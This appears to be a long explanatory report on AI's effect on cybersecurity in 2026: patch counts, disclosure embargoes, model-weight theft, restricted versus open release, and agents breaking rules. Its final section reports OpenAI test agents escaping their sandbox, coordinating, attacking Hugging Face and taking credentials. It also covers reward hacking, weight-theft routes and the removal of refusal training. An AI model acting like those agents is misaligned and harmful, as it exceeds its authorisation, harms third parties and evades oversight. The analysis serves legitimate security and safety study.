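Help Net Security reports that the frameworks attackers now use are fast but leave traces in network traffic that defenders can detect. Google expects them to become stealthier and more autonomous. The price of running them may not hold attackers back, since in 2026 criminals broke into companies' cloud accounts, ran language models at the owners' expense, and resold the access. In some cases this cost the owners more than $100,000 a day.

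## Whether attackers or defenders gain

Anyone who finds a flaw in a program can repair it or use it to break in, so better tools for finding flaws help both sides. Bruce Schneier has given reasons to expect either side to gain.

Schneier became known in the 1990s for *Applied Cryptography*, an encryption handbook for programmers, and has since written more about institutions than about codes. His DEF CON talk on AI and loopholes developed from his book *A Hacker's Mind*. On his blog, Schneier (2025) announced another book, *Rewiring Democracy*, about AI in politics and government.

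His October 2025 essay on autonomous hacking had two co-authors who defend companies for a living. Heather Adkins is Google's chief information security officer and Gadi Evron is chief executive of Knostic, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. Adkins and colleagues warned that attacks could soon outpace everyone's ability to respond. They argued that an AI agent can be useful to a criminal without matching an elite hacker, as long as it does better on speed, scale, scope or sophistication. One of their examples was Russian malware, discovered in Ukraine in July 2025, that used a language model to write its commands during the attack.

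In the essay, Adkins and colleagues also sketch how defenders might catch up, though they call all of it speculation. AI would first let many more people search for flaws, and companies would then search for them routinely, a practice the essay calls VulnOps. Software makers would have AI find and repair flaws before a product shipped. Eventually customers would use their own AI agents to repair software they had bought, without waiting for its maker, although it is unclear who would be liable if such a repair broke something.

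### Where the time goes

To protect users from a flaw, somebody has to find it, report it and fix it, and then users have to install the fix. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the other steps.

According to a timeline that Willison reproduces, the security firm Wiz found a flaw in PHP on 19 August 2026 with the help of two language models. Within two days its researchers had confirmed that a stranger could use it to run commands on websites built with Drupal or WordPress. They reported it on 24 August. PHP's security team acknowledged the report on 21 September and released the fix on 21 October. Wiz took five days to find, confirm and report the flaw, and the fix came out 58 days after the report.

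Reporting can take longer than it used to because AI produces so many reports. Willison (2026) relays an account from Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage. Rclone received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. About three-quarters contained something that needed attention. GitHub now takes three or four weeks, up from two or three days, to assign a flaw its CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to track it.

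Models can also draft repairs, but somebody has to check them. Willison and Alex Garcia used three models to audit Datasette and then spent almost a week on the fixes. For most fixes, one person wrote a test that exposed the flaw and the other wrote the repair.

An attacker doesn't need to report or fix anything, and can start from somebody else's fix. PentesterLab (2026) notes that a short, tidy fix, which programmers normally consider good practice, shows very precisely what the flaw is. Hiding the fix among thousands of lines of unrelated changes no longer helps much, because a model can read them all.

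### Microsoft's record months

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes together once a month. In September 2026 Schneier cited about 570 fixes in July, 620 in August and 972 in September as "a good example of AI helping the defenders more than the attackers". He predicted that the number would keep rising as models improved, then fall as fewer flaws remained to be found. He did not say when it would peak or how high.

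The August figure of 622 is probably a mistake. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Shatters Patch Tuesday Record With 974 CVE Fixes in September 2026* (2026) gives 400 for that month, and CrowdStrike's *September 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) reports that September's total was more than double August's. The number 622 appeared in the title of IST's *Two Sandbox Escapes, One Coalition, and 622 Patches* (2026), published on 5 August, before Microsoft's August release, and seems to be a broader count of July's fixes.

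Counts of Microsoft's security fixes differ partly because some include flaws in Chromium, the Google software that Microsoft's Edge browser is built on. For November, ITHome's *同比增 1860.32%* (2026) gives 1,235 fixes and Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives 1,093. The difference equals the number of Edge flaws in ITHome's list, 142.

The 2026 column below uses the narrower counts, from Infosecurity Magazine and Splashtop's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026). The 2025 column comes from ITHome.

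| Month | Fixes in 2025 | Fixes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July | 130 | 570 |
| August | 111 | 400 |
| September | 86 | 974 |
| October | 172 | 1,413 |
| November | 63 | 1,094 |

October's rise fits Schneier's forecast. November's fall of 23% might be the start of the decline he expected, but the count fell by even more in August and then set a record the next month. The count can also fall because engineers finished fewer repairs, even if models found just as many flaws. Other companies showed no sign of running out of flaws to fix. SAP, which makes business software, had its largest monthly release ever in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (2026), and Google fixed 213 flaws in a single Chrome release.

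Schneier's forecast also assumes that models can run out of flaws to find. But programmers keep writing new code with flaws in it, and a better model finds some that its predecessor missed. The count may therefore level off well above the old figure of about 100 a month. A cleaner test would be to search an unchanged program every month with the same model and budget, and see whether the model finds fewer new flaws over time.

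A record number of fixes doesn't show that defenders are gaining, even if AI found most of the flaws. Microsoft knew of attacks on only one of the flaws it fixed in November, and nobody can tell how many of the others an attacker would have discovered. The fixes also protect only customers who install them.

### One flaw, two clocks

Suppose 10,000 machines run a program with one flaw, and nobody attacks it before the maker publishes a fix on day 0. Half the machines have the fix after *H* days, half of the remainder after another *H* days, and so on. An attacker studies the fix and has a working exploit after *E* days. The share of machines still exposed at that moment is

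2^(−*E*/*H*)

Data from Verizon's yearly report on break-ins suggest a realistic value for *H*. In the latest report, the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days among more than 13,000 organisations, up from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop. Well-run organisations do better, but even they still had 60% to 70% of cases open after a week, according to CISO Platform's account of Verizon's findings. At that pace, half the machines would have the fix after about 11 days.

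| Days until half the machines have the fix | Exposed if the exploit takes 30 days | Exposed if the exploit takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 62% | 98% |
| 11 | 15% | 94% |
| 1 | almost none | 50% |

Faster exploits do the most damage to the advantage that a well-run organisation gets from patching quickly. It used to finish most of its patching before an exploit existed. Now it is nearly as exposed on the first day as a slower organisation, although its machines stay exposed for an average of about 15 days, compared with 61 at the slower one.

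Once attackers can write an exploit in a day, they gain almost nothing by writing it faster. From then on, the outcome depends on how quickly people install fixes, and AI has done little so far to speed that up. Many companies hold an update back until they have checked that it won't break anything, and a thousand fixes a month gives them more to check.

The example leaves out attacks that begin before there is a fix. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that, for flaws exploited in 2025, attacks began an average of seven days before the fix appeared. Installing the fix promptly can shorten such an attack but can't prevent it. AI is unlikely to be the main reason attacks now begin earlier. The average was 63 days after the fix in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, so most of the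 change came before models were much use for writing exploits.

### Equipment that nobody updates

Some machines never receive the fix. If 5% of the 10,000 belong to owners who don't install updates, 500 stay vulnerable for as long as they remain in use. Thomas Ptacek predicted attacks on machines like these, such as hospital printers and regional banks' routers. Schneier and Barath Raghavan also expect some repairs to arrive much later than others, with "a few years of constant hacks" in the meantime, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), where Schneier is an affiliate.

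Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* gives a reason to expect fewer such attacks than Ptacek expects. Models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as Linux and the major browsers. They are probably worst at medical devices, industrial controls and other obscure systems, unless an attacker who knows the field helps them. This protection may not last, since it depends on what the next models learn.

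The number of potential attackers is also growing. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) warns that people can now carry out attacks without understanding them. Those who spent years learning to break into computers usually learned a profession's rules as well, but an outsider with an AI agent may never have come across them.

Large companies leave machines unpatched too. In September more than 22,000 corporate email servers running Microsoft Exchange lacked fixes for flaws with working exploits, according to an expert quoted in The Record's *Microsoft posts nearly 1,000 bugs for Patch Tuesday*. Chris Goettl of Ivanti, which sells software for managing updates, told Krebs on Security that 44% of the flaws attackers used in 2026 were in remote-access and management tools or in edge devices, which connect a company's network to the internet. Only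 about 40% were in operating systems, browsers and similar products that companies can patch continuously.

### Whether secrecy still buys time

Researchers who find a flaw usually report it privately and agree to keep quiet until a fix is ready. This is called coordinated disclosure, and the period of silence is an embargo. The embargo works if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime.

Open-source projects have a particular difficulty because they often discuss and test fixes in public. Linux developers have sometimes dealt with this by publishing a fix without mentioning security and telling only a closed list of engineers why it matters. The blogger jefftk (2026), in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, describes how this failed for Hyunwoo Kim that spring. Kim noticed that the fixes for a Linux flaw called Copy Fail were incomplete, and he quietly shared a better one the same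 day. Somebody else saw the change, worked out its security implications and made them public.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported a faster case in August. About ten minutes after a fix was posted for discussion, his website began receiving requests that tried to exploit that kind of flaw by reading files outside its public folder. He then showed that his own agents could find the flaw from a rough idea of it, using DeepSeek V4 Pro after Claude Fable refused the task.

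Madhavapeddy concluded that open-source projects would have to change how they handle security reports. Willison is sometimes quoted for this conclusion, but he was passing it on. He agreed with it and called for new processes, without saying what they should be.

The requests are weaker evidence than the experiment. Automated scanners try this trick on websites all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence, and Willison doesn't report that any of the requests succeeded. In the experiment, Madhavapeddy knew there was a flaw to find, while a stranger acting on rumours would waste effort on false ones. But even a modest success rate would matter for fixes that reach users slowly. Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* describes a flaw in an OCaml web package that matches his account, and at the end of August every version Debian distributed was still vulnerable.

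The PHP embargo failed in October without anyone having to rediscover the flaws. Their CVE numbers, but no technical details, leaked two days before the planned release of the fix. PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day. Then Calif, one of the firms that had reported the flaws, accidentally published a video of its exploit. It deleted the video, but copies spread and helped other people write exploits before the fix was out.

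One response is to keep fewer flaws secret. On a mailing list for open-source security, Jeremy Stanley (2026) said he would keep advising colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary, and to be careful about typing secret details into public AI services. He also lists the counterargument that these services are slow and expensive, so saying someone else could use one to find the same flaw amounts to saying that anyone could find anything with enough time and money. Stanley wrote this in April, and Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that cost has since become less of an obstacle.

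Publishing everything at once reveals the flaw to every attacker before any user can install a repair. A shorter embargo looks more promising, but the maintainers would have to work faster. PHP's maintainers took 28 of the 58 days just to acknowledge the report.

### The August letter

On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. It begins, "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses." Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes this window as a matter of months.

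Schneier summarised the letter as a warning that organisations have less and less time to patch, but its signatories also want organisations to replace old systems, remove unnecessary permissions and treat security as urgently as they would an incident already under way. If a hospital can't install a fix without interrupting care, they ask it to protect the machine in other ways and check that the protection works. They want governments to pay to defend essential services that lack money or staff.

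The letter sets no deadlines and binds nobody, as TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* points out. Its main remedy is to give defenders more capable AI, which several of the signatories sell. It appeared the day after OpenAI published its report on how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the AI companies offer to pay for part of the work. The warning about neglected systems also agrees with figures from Verizon, which has less to gain from selling models.

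### What would show who is winning

The number of fixes measures how hard people are searching for flaws. A better measure would be how many flaws attackers use. By November 2026, the industry had assigned CVE numbers to about 95,000 flaws that year, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added 217 to its list of those known to be under attack, or about one for every 440. AI inflates the total, so this share could fall even while attacks increased.

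The absolute number avoids this problem. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* counts 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers used in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. Rapid7 sells security products, and better detection could account for some of the rise, but the trend favours attackers.

The time defenders take to install fixes would show whether they are keeping up. Verizon's median of 43 days doesn't show this yet, because its data end in October 2025 (CPO Magazine, 2026) and Microsoft released many more fixes the following summer. If Verizon's next report covers the same months a year later, it will include most of that increase. A median below 43 days, despite the additional fixes, would be good evidence for Schneier's optimism.

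It would also help to know whether the software's maker had already published a fix for each flaw that attackers used. If most attacks used flaws that already had fixes, defenders would need to install fixes faster. Otherwise, they would need to find flaws faster. Researchers would have to count hospitals and small firms separately from companies with their own security teams, because break-ins at hospitals and small firms could rise even while the overall number fell.

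## Keeping powerful models away from attackers: theft, restricted release and open weights

If defenders get a powerful model before attackers do, they can use the head start to find and fix flaws. A developer can give them that head start by choosing who may use the model, but it ends if somebody steals the weights or another developer publishes an equally capable model.

### What a thief gains by copying the weights

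A criminal who asks a hosted model for an exploit has to send the request to the developer's computers. The model may refuse, and a separate filter may block the request or the answer. The developer can also notice a suspicious pattern of requests, close the account, and change its filters when a new jailbreak spreads.

Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's filters or an account that anyone could close. The copy keeps its refusal training, which is part of the weights. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. Anyone with the weights can also search for jailbreaks for as long as they like, and the developer can't see the attempts or recall the copy.

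Stealing a model may also cost far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American non-profit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

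The largest models take up terabytes and need expensive hardware, so an ordinary criminal might not be able to run one. But a thief can sell the weights or post them online for others to use. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time. It cites news reports of leaked models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

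The study's lead author was Sella Nevo, who directed RAND's Meselson Center and had earlier led flood forecasting at Google. He and his colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights.

Some ways to steal a model are familiar, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated or tricking an employee into giving up a password. A thief might also find a second copy of the weights on a less secure machine, bribe or blackmail an employee, or get an accomplice hired. The list also includes eavesdropping on the signals that equipment gives off, and armed break-ins. Some attackers can build an imitation of a hosted model without entering the company's systems, by sending it many questions and using the answers.

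Strong protection against one kind of attack does little against the others. A company with excellent encryption can still lose its weights to an employee who takes a bribe. RAND judged eight of the 38 attack routes realistic only for the two most capable kinds of attacker, both state-backed, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered those routes.

The study defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. The table's definitions come from *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which reproduces them from the original study. Nevo worked on both studies.

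| Level | Attacker it should stop | Scale of the attack | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or company insider | Ten experienced people, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed group on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, with state resources | $10 million |
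| SL5 | Most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, with state resources | $1 billion |

Insiders belong at SL3, even though they have far less money than a syndicate, because they already have access. RAND says a system at SL4 can "likely" stop most attacks of the kind listed, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim this.

At SL3, staff work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult, and an attacker must get through two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. At SL5, a company keeps the weights, except for the copies that serve customers, on a network with no connection to the outside world.

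SL4 includes a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A terabyte takes about 17 minutes to copy at a gigabyte per second but more than 11 days at a megabyte per second, which gives the company time to notice a theft. The limit must leave room for the model's answers, which need little capacity because they are text. If 10,000 customers each receive 400 bytes a second, the limit has to be at least four megabytes a second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity would copy a terabyte in about three days.

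Some experts thought this measure would be extremely useful and cause little disruption, while others thought it would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate use. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on no more than a few dozen.

They disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought the measures at SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The public record can't settle this, because governments rarely reveal such operations. The levels therefore summarise expert judgement, and nobody has tested whether a company at SL4 stops the attackers listed for that level.

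In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* later described a design for running models and said engineers could build it with proven technology. The design uses hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. It also requires limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, which would make it hard to run a public chatbot this way. Because of these restrictions, RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency services and trials.

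Even perfect protection for a model's weights would leave its training methods exposed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found these methods harder to protect, because an engineer can explain a valuable technique in a short conversation. A thief who learns a technique still needs the computers, data and staff to use it, whereas stolen weights are the finished result.

### Where the leading developers stand in 2026

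*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3. At that level, they could probably stop a criminal gang but not a state. The commentary cites no evidence for the overall rating, and outsiders can't inspect most of the companies' defences, so the estimate is uncertain.

According to the same commentary, Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on certain systems, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits how fast data can leave, but it uses network controls rather than the hardware limit that SL4 requires.

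Anthropic also made several basic mistakes in the spring of 2026. In March, a wrongly configured publishing system revealed information about Claude Mythos before the company announced the model. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code. In April, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos on the day Anthropic launched its limited release. None of these incidents involved a reported theft of weights, but they are reason to doubt that the company consistently meets the standard it aims for.

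*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes a version of Anthropic's safety policy in which the company promised protection against theft by states once its models could greatly accelerate AI research. According to the post, Anthropic was the only company to say it wanted this level of protection, and it did not seem to be on track to achieve it in time.

The models that most need protection may be ones the public never uses. Companies keep versions without refusal training for their own tests, and sometimes train a model to behave dangerously to study it. A thief who stole one of these models wouldn't have to remove any safeguards. *Closing the AI Security Gap* therefore recommends that companies list their internal models and protect the riskiest ones more strongly than the products they sell. That protection should start at a level that would stop a routine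 state operation.

### Choosing who may use a model

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it gave access to selected partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners send requests to Anthropic's computers and never receive the weights. This made the contractor incident less serious than theft of the weights would have been, because a developer can cut off access but can't take back a stolen copy.

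OpenAI restricted its models' cyber features. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gave vetted defenders special versions of the models. One of these, GPT-5.4 Cyber, had extra training in security work and refused fewer requests. GPT-5.5 Cyber followed three weeks later and differed from the ordinary GPT-5.5 mainly in being more permissive.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. OpenAI released Astra more widely than Anthropic had released Mythos, but the general version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

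An attacker who wanted to misuse Mythos under the April arrangement needed access through one of the partners, whereas an attacker with an ordinary account might be able to misuse Astra by jailbreaking it, because the general version may still have the underlying skill it refuses to use. OpenAI's approach lets far more people use the model for other work, but it relies more on refusal training and filters.

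Despite his remark about the publicity value of such warnings, Willison wrote in the title of his post on Glasswing that the restriction "sounds necessary to me".

One company's restraint may not delay attackers for long if its competitors are close behind. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*, relaying a report by Ars Technica, says AISI's tests found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos. AISI dates both models to April. Anthropic therefore could not have controlled access to this level of skill by itself. The result doesn't show that the danger was exaggerated, since two companies may have reached the same dangerous level at the same time.

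### When a safeguard stops the defender

Thomas Ptacek worries about how governments might restrict AI security research. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, which he published before Anthropic announced Mythos, he predicts that new rules will probably be "incoherent and ineffective" and will hurt defenders more than attackers. For example, a ban on using models to find flaws would stop a hospital's security team but not a ransomware gang. He also expected Chinese open-weight models, to which such rules would not apply, to have the same capabilities within nine months.

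A friend of Ptacek's who works on policy is less worried, pointing out that California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, failed and that US policy recognises the defensive uses of AI in security research. Ptacek's argument is strongest against broad bans. A rule requiring developers to protect their weights, for example, would not stop a hospital from testing its own network.

Hugging Face ran into a similar problem in July 2026, though no new law was involved. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, the company wanted a model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that the company first tried commercial models and that their providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

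Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. It says that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days and that none of the stolen credentials in the log left its systems. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open models when the two companies made contact.

Hugging Face did not name the commercial models at first. According to Fortune (2026), it later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

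This is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct a real defender in an emergency. But unlike a small hospital, Hugging Face distributes open models as its main business and has the staff and hardware to run a large one at short notice. Hugging Face says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Joining a programme like OpenAI's beforehand could have prevented the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send the log, including the credentials in it, to somebody else.

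### Marginal risk

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, about exaggerated claims for AI. In the essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they argue that controlling a model's answers isn't enough to make it safe, because the same answer can be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it. When someone asks a model for a marketing email, for example, the request doesn't reveal whether they will add a malicious link. Hugging Face's log is a similar case, since identical commands can be part of an attack or an investigation.

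They also proposed a test for open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), written with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and others. The test measures marginal risk, the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Showing that an open model can help write phishing emails isn't enough to establish marginal risk, since criminals could already write them.

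An analyst first specifies the threat, then estimates how much of it would exist without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then assesses the evidence that open models add to the harm and how hard it would be to defend against the added harm, and must also state the assumptions and uncertainties. In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws automatically, but considerable for fake intimate images of real people.

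The first of those judgements needs to be reassessed, because models have become much better at writing exploits since then. The comparison with closed models is still relevant. The group that misused Claude Code in 2025 didn't need an open model, because it tricked a closed one. But Anthropic discovered the attack and could report it. If the group had run an open model on its own computers, no developer would have been monitoring its use, and the marginal risk of open models should include that loss of monitoring.

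Comparisons of open and closed models should also include price. AISI calculates that a long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and DeepSeek's model did not get as far in the attack. Even so, an attacker may accept a weaker model if 70 attempts with it cost about as much as one with Claude.

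The test can also mislead if analysts apply it to one release at a time. A new open model that is slightly better than the last adds little risk by itself, but ten such releases could add a lot, even though each one passed. Analysts can avoid this by also comparing the latest model with the tools that existed at some fixed date.

Yann LeCun makes a broader case for openness. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, and the company released the weights of its Llama models during his time there. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and thinks it would be dangerous for democracy if a few companies controlled all of those assistants. He also argues that open models become safer because many people can examine and improve them.

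The second argument works better for ordinary software than for model weights. Outsiders can read open-source code and fix its flaws, and users can install the fixes. Nobody can read weights that way, and an attacker has no reason to replace a permissive copy of a model with a safer one. Open weights do help safety researchers, including a team at AISI that needs them. Companies also benefit, because they can keep their data private and nobody can change or withdraw the model they depend on.

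When Anthropic reported the 2025 attacks, LeCun accused people in the industry of using dubious studies to scare the public into regulating open models out of existence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such rules, as Meta had in opposing them. But independent tests have since shown that models can carry out long attacks. LeCun also doubts that language models will ever reach human-level intelligence, but they can exploit a neglected print server without it.

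His argument about concentrated power doesn't depend on the cyber risk being small, because someone could accept that open models help criminals and still think control by a few companies is more dangerous. Measurements of marginal risk can't settle that disagreement, but they can show how much extra crime a supporter of open weights would have to accept.

### How long restriction lasts

AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

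The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. The upper figure comes from simulated company networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, none with active defenders. AISI also did little to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

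The headline range makes DeepSeek V4-Pro look stronger than it is. The model trailed by five months on the short tasks, but on the main network test it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest models for cyber work even when it was new.

A more serious limitation is that the estimate compares open models with closed ones released before Mythos. Mythos was far better than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits. On the main network test, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled, whereas Mythos sometimes finished the attack. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the recent jump. The data don't support a precise forecast for an open equivalent of Mythos, although adding four to seven months to April would suggest one between August and November 2026.

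A later test of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, suggests that catching up may take longer. According to The Decoder, AISI and its American counterpart found that K3 beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. The test used 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measured how far each model got towards a working exploit. K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

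How much a delay helps depends on how quickly defenders use it. Suppose they use a restricted model to find a flaw on the first day. The fix appears 58 days later, as long as PHP's developers took after Wiz's report, and then half of the remaining unpatched machines install it every 43 days, the median in Verizon's data. If attackers get an equivalent open model after four months, 37% of the machines are still exposed. After seven months 8% are, and after Ptacek's nine months 3% are.

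These figures are optimistic, because defenders won't find every flaw on the first day. Some owners never install fixes, so a longer delay only postpones the danger to their machines unless they replace or disconnect them. If a thief copied the restricted model's weights in the first week, attackers would have the model before the fix existed.

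## Agents that break rules when nobody is attacking

A researcher once tried to teach a robot vacuum cleaner not to bump into things. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back. Schneier uses this example to explain reward hacking, in which an AI system meets its goal in a way its designers didn't want.

An agent that can write exploits may cheat at a task by attacking somebody else's computers, even if nobody has stolen or jailbroken the model. That can do more harm than a cheating vacuum cleaner that scratches the furniture. Such attacks happened in July 2026 in tests at OpenAI and at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

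### What a request leaves out

Schneier developed his explanation with Barath Raghavan, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) begins with a request for coffee. If you ask a friend for coffee, they will pour you a cup or buy you one. They won't bring you a bag of raw beans or grab a stranger's cup, even though you never told them not to.

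No request can list all its exceptions. People manage because they share enough background to guess what was meant, and they can ask when they aren't sure. Agents have less of this background. They also have more freedom than older assistants such as Siri, and can take many steps without checking back. Schneier and Raghavan therefore compare agents to the genies of folklore, which grant a wish as worded, to the wisher's regret.

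In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) describe two ways an agent can go wrong without an attacker. It may misread the request, for example by changing your phone number when you ask it to deal with spam calls. Or it may do exactly what you wanted but harm other people in the process. They mention an agent that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations.

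### The genie coefficient

Schneier and Raghavan want a "genie coefficient" to measure the gap between what a user asked for and what the agent did, judged by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. The name plays on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure how far a country's incomes are from perfect equality. Simple failures, such as fetching the wrong quarter's sales figures, wouldn't count. Neither would prompt injection, because the agent is then following somebody else's wishes.

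To measure this rule-breaking, testers would put an agent in a sealed copy of a real system and give it tasks with tempting shortcuts. Suppose Anna asks for a seat on a sold-out flight. The agent could tell her the flight is full and suggest another, or it could break into the airline's booking database and add a reservation. Some tasks should be impossible to complete without breaking the rules, so that the agent has a real incentive to break them.

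Schneier and Raghavan would score agents on their worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. They would also run the same model with different amounts of freedom to learn which limits stop it from breaking rules. The score also has to count useful work, because otherwise an agent that refused every request would score perfectly.

Nobody has built this benchmark yet, and the proposal has no formula. The distance between a wish and an action has no unit like the pounds or dollars used for income. Somebody would have to decide how many cancelled gym bookings are as bad as one deleted database, and reasonable people will disagree. The benchmark would also need separate tests for coding, law, medicine and other fields, which would make a single number even harder to interpret.

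Readers of Schneier's blog raised two practical objections. Agents may recognise that they are in a test and behave better than usual. A test that tempts agents to break out also needs a secure container, and OpenAI's had just failed.

*The Genie Problem* (2026), from the newsletter EHO Musings, disputes that the idea is new, on the grounds that ever since ChatGPT appeared, people have tried to measure whether models follow users' intent. Schneier and Raghavan do cite earlier benchmarks, including some for reward hacking in coding agents. They claim that nothing yet ties this work together.

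### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI (2026) wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it left off the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products and used models that were less likely to refuse. The agents had no direct internet access, but they got out through a server they were allowed to use for installing software.

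OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have worked separately then left each other messages and divided up the work. They obtained some private data and credentials from Hugging Face before taking control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's security alerts detected this on 19 July, six days after the main intrusion at Hugging Face ended.

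Impossible tasks seem to have been a large part of the cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

Many of the agents already had the right answer by then. Some had read the published description of ExploitGym and inferred that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answer, so they kept going. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, and the break-in didn't improve any agent's score.

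The agents' written reasoning shows that they didn't all behave alike. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised but would help with the goal. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code there, then went ahead after a different agent posted the word "GO". This is close to a prompt injection, since the agent accepted another agent's message as permission, but no person had planted the message. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

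OpenAI also found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the systems around them during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says may have made the model more likely to try similar things in the test.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. That excludes the attack on OpenAI's own cluster after 13 July and the weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in those earlier weeks the company missed several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments.

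### The 122 British runs

AISI's agents did not need to escape, because the institute had given them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute wanted them to have what a capable human attacker would have. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

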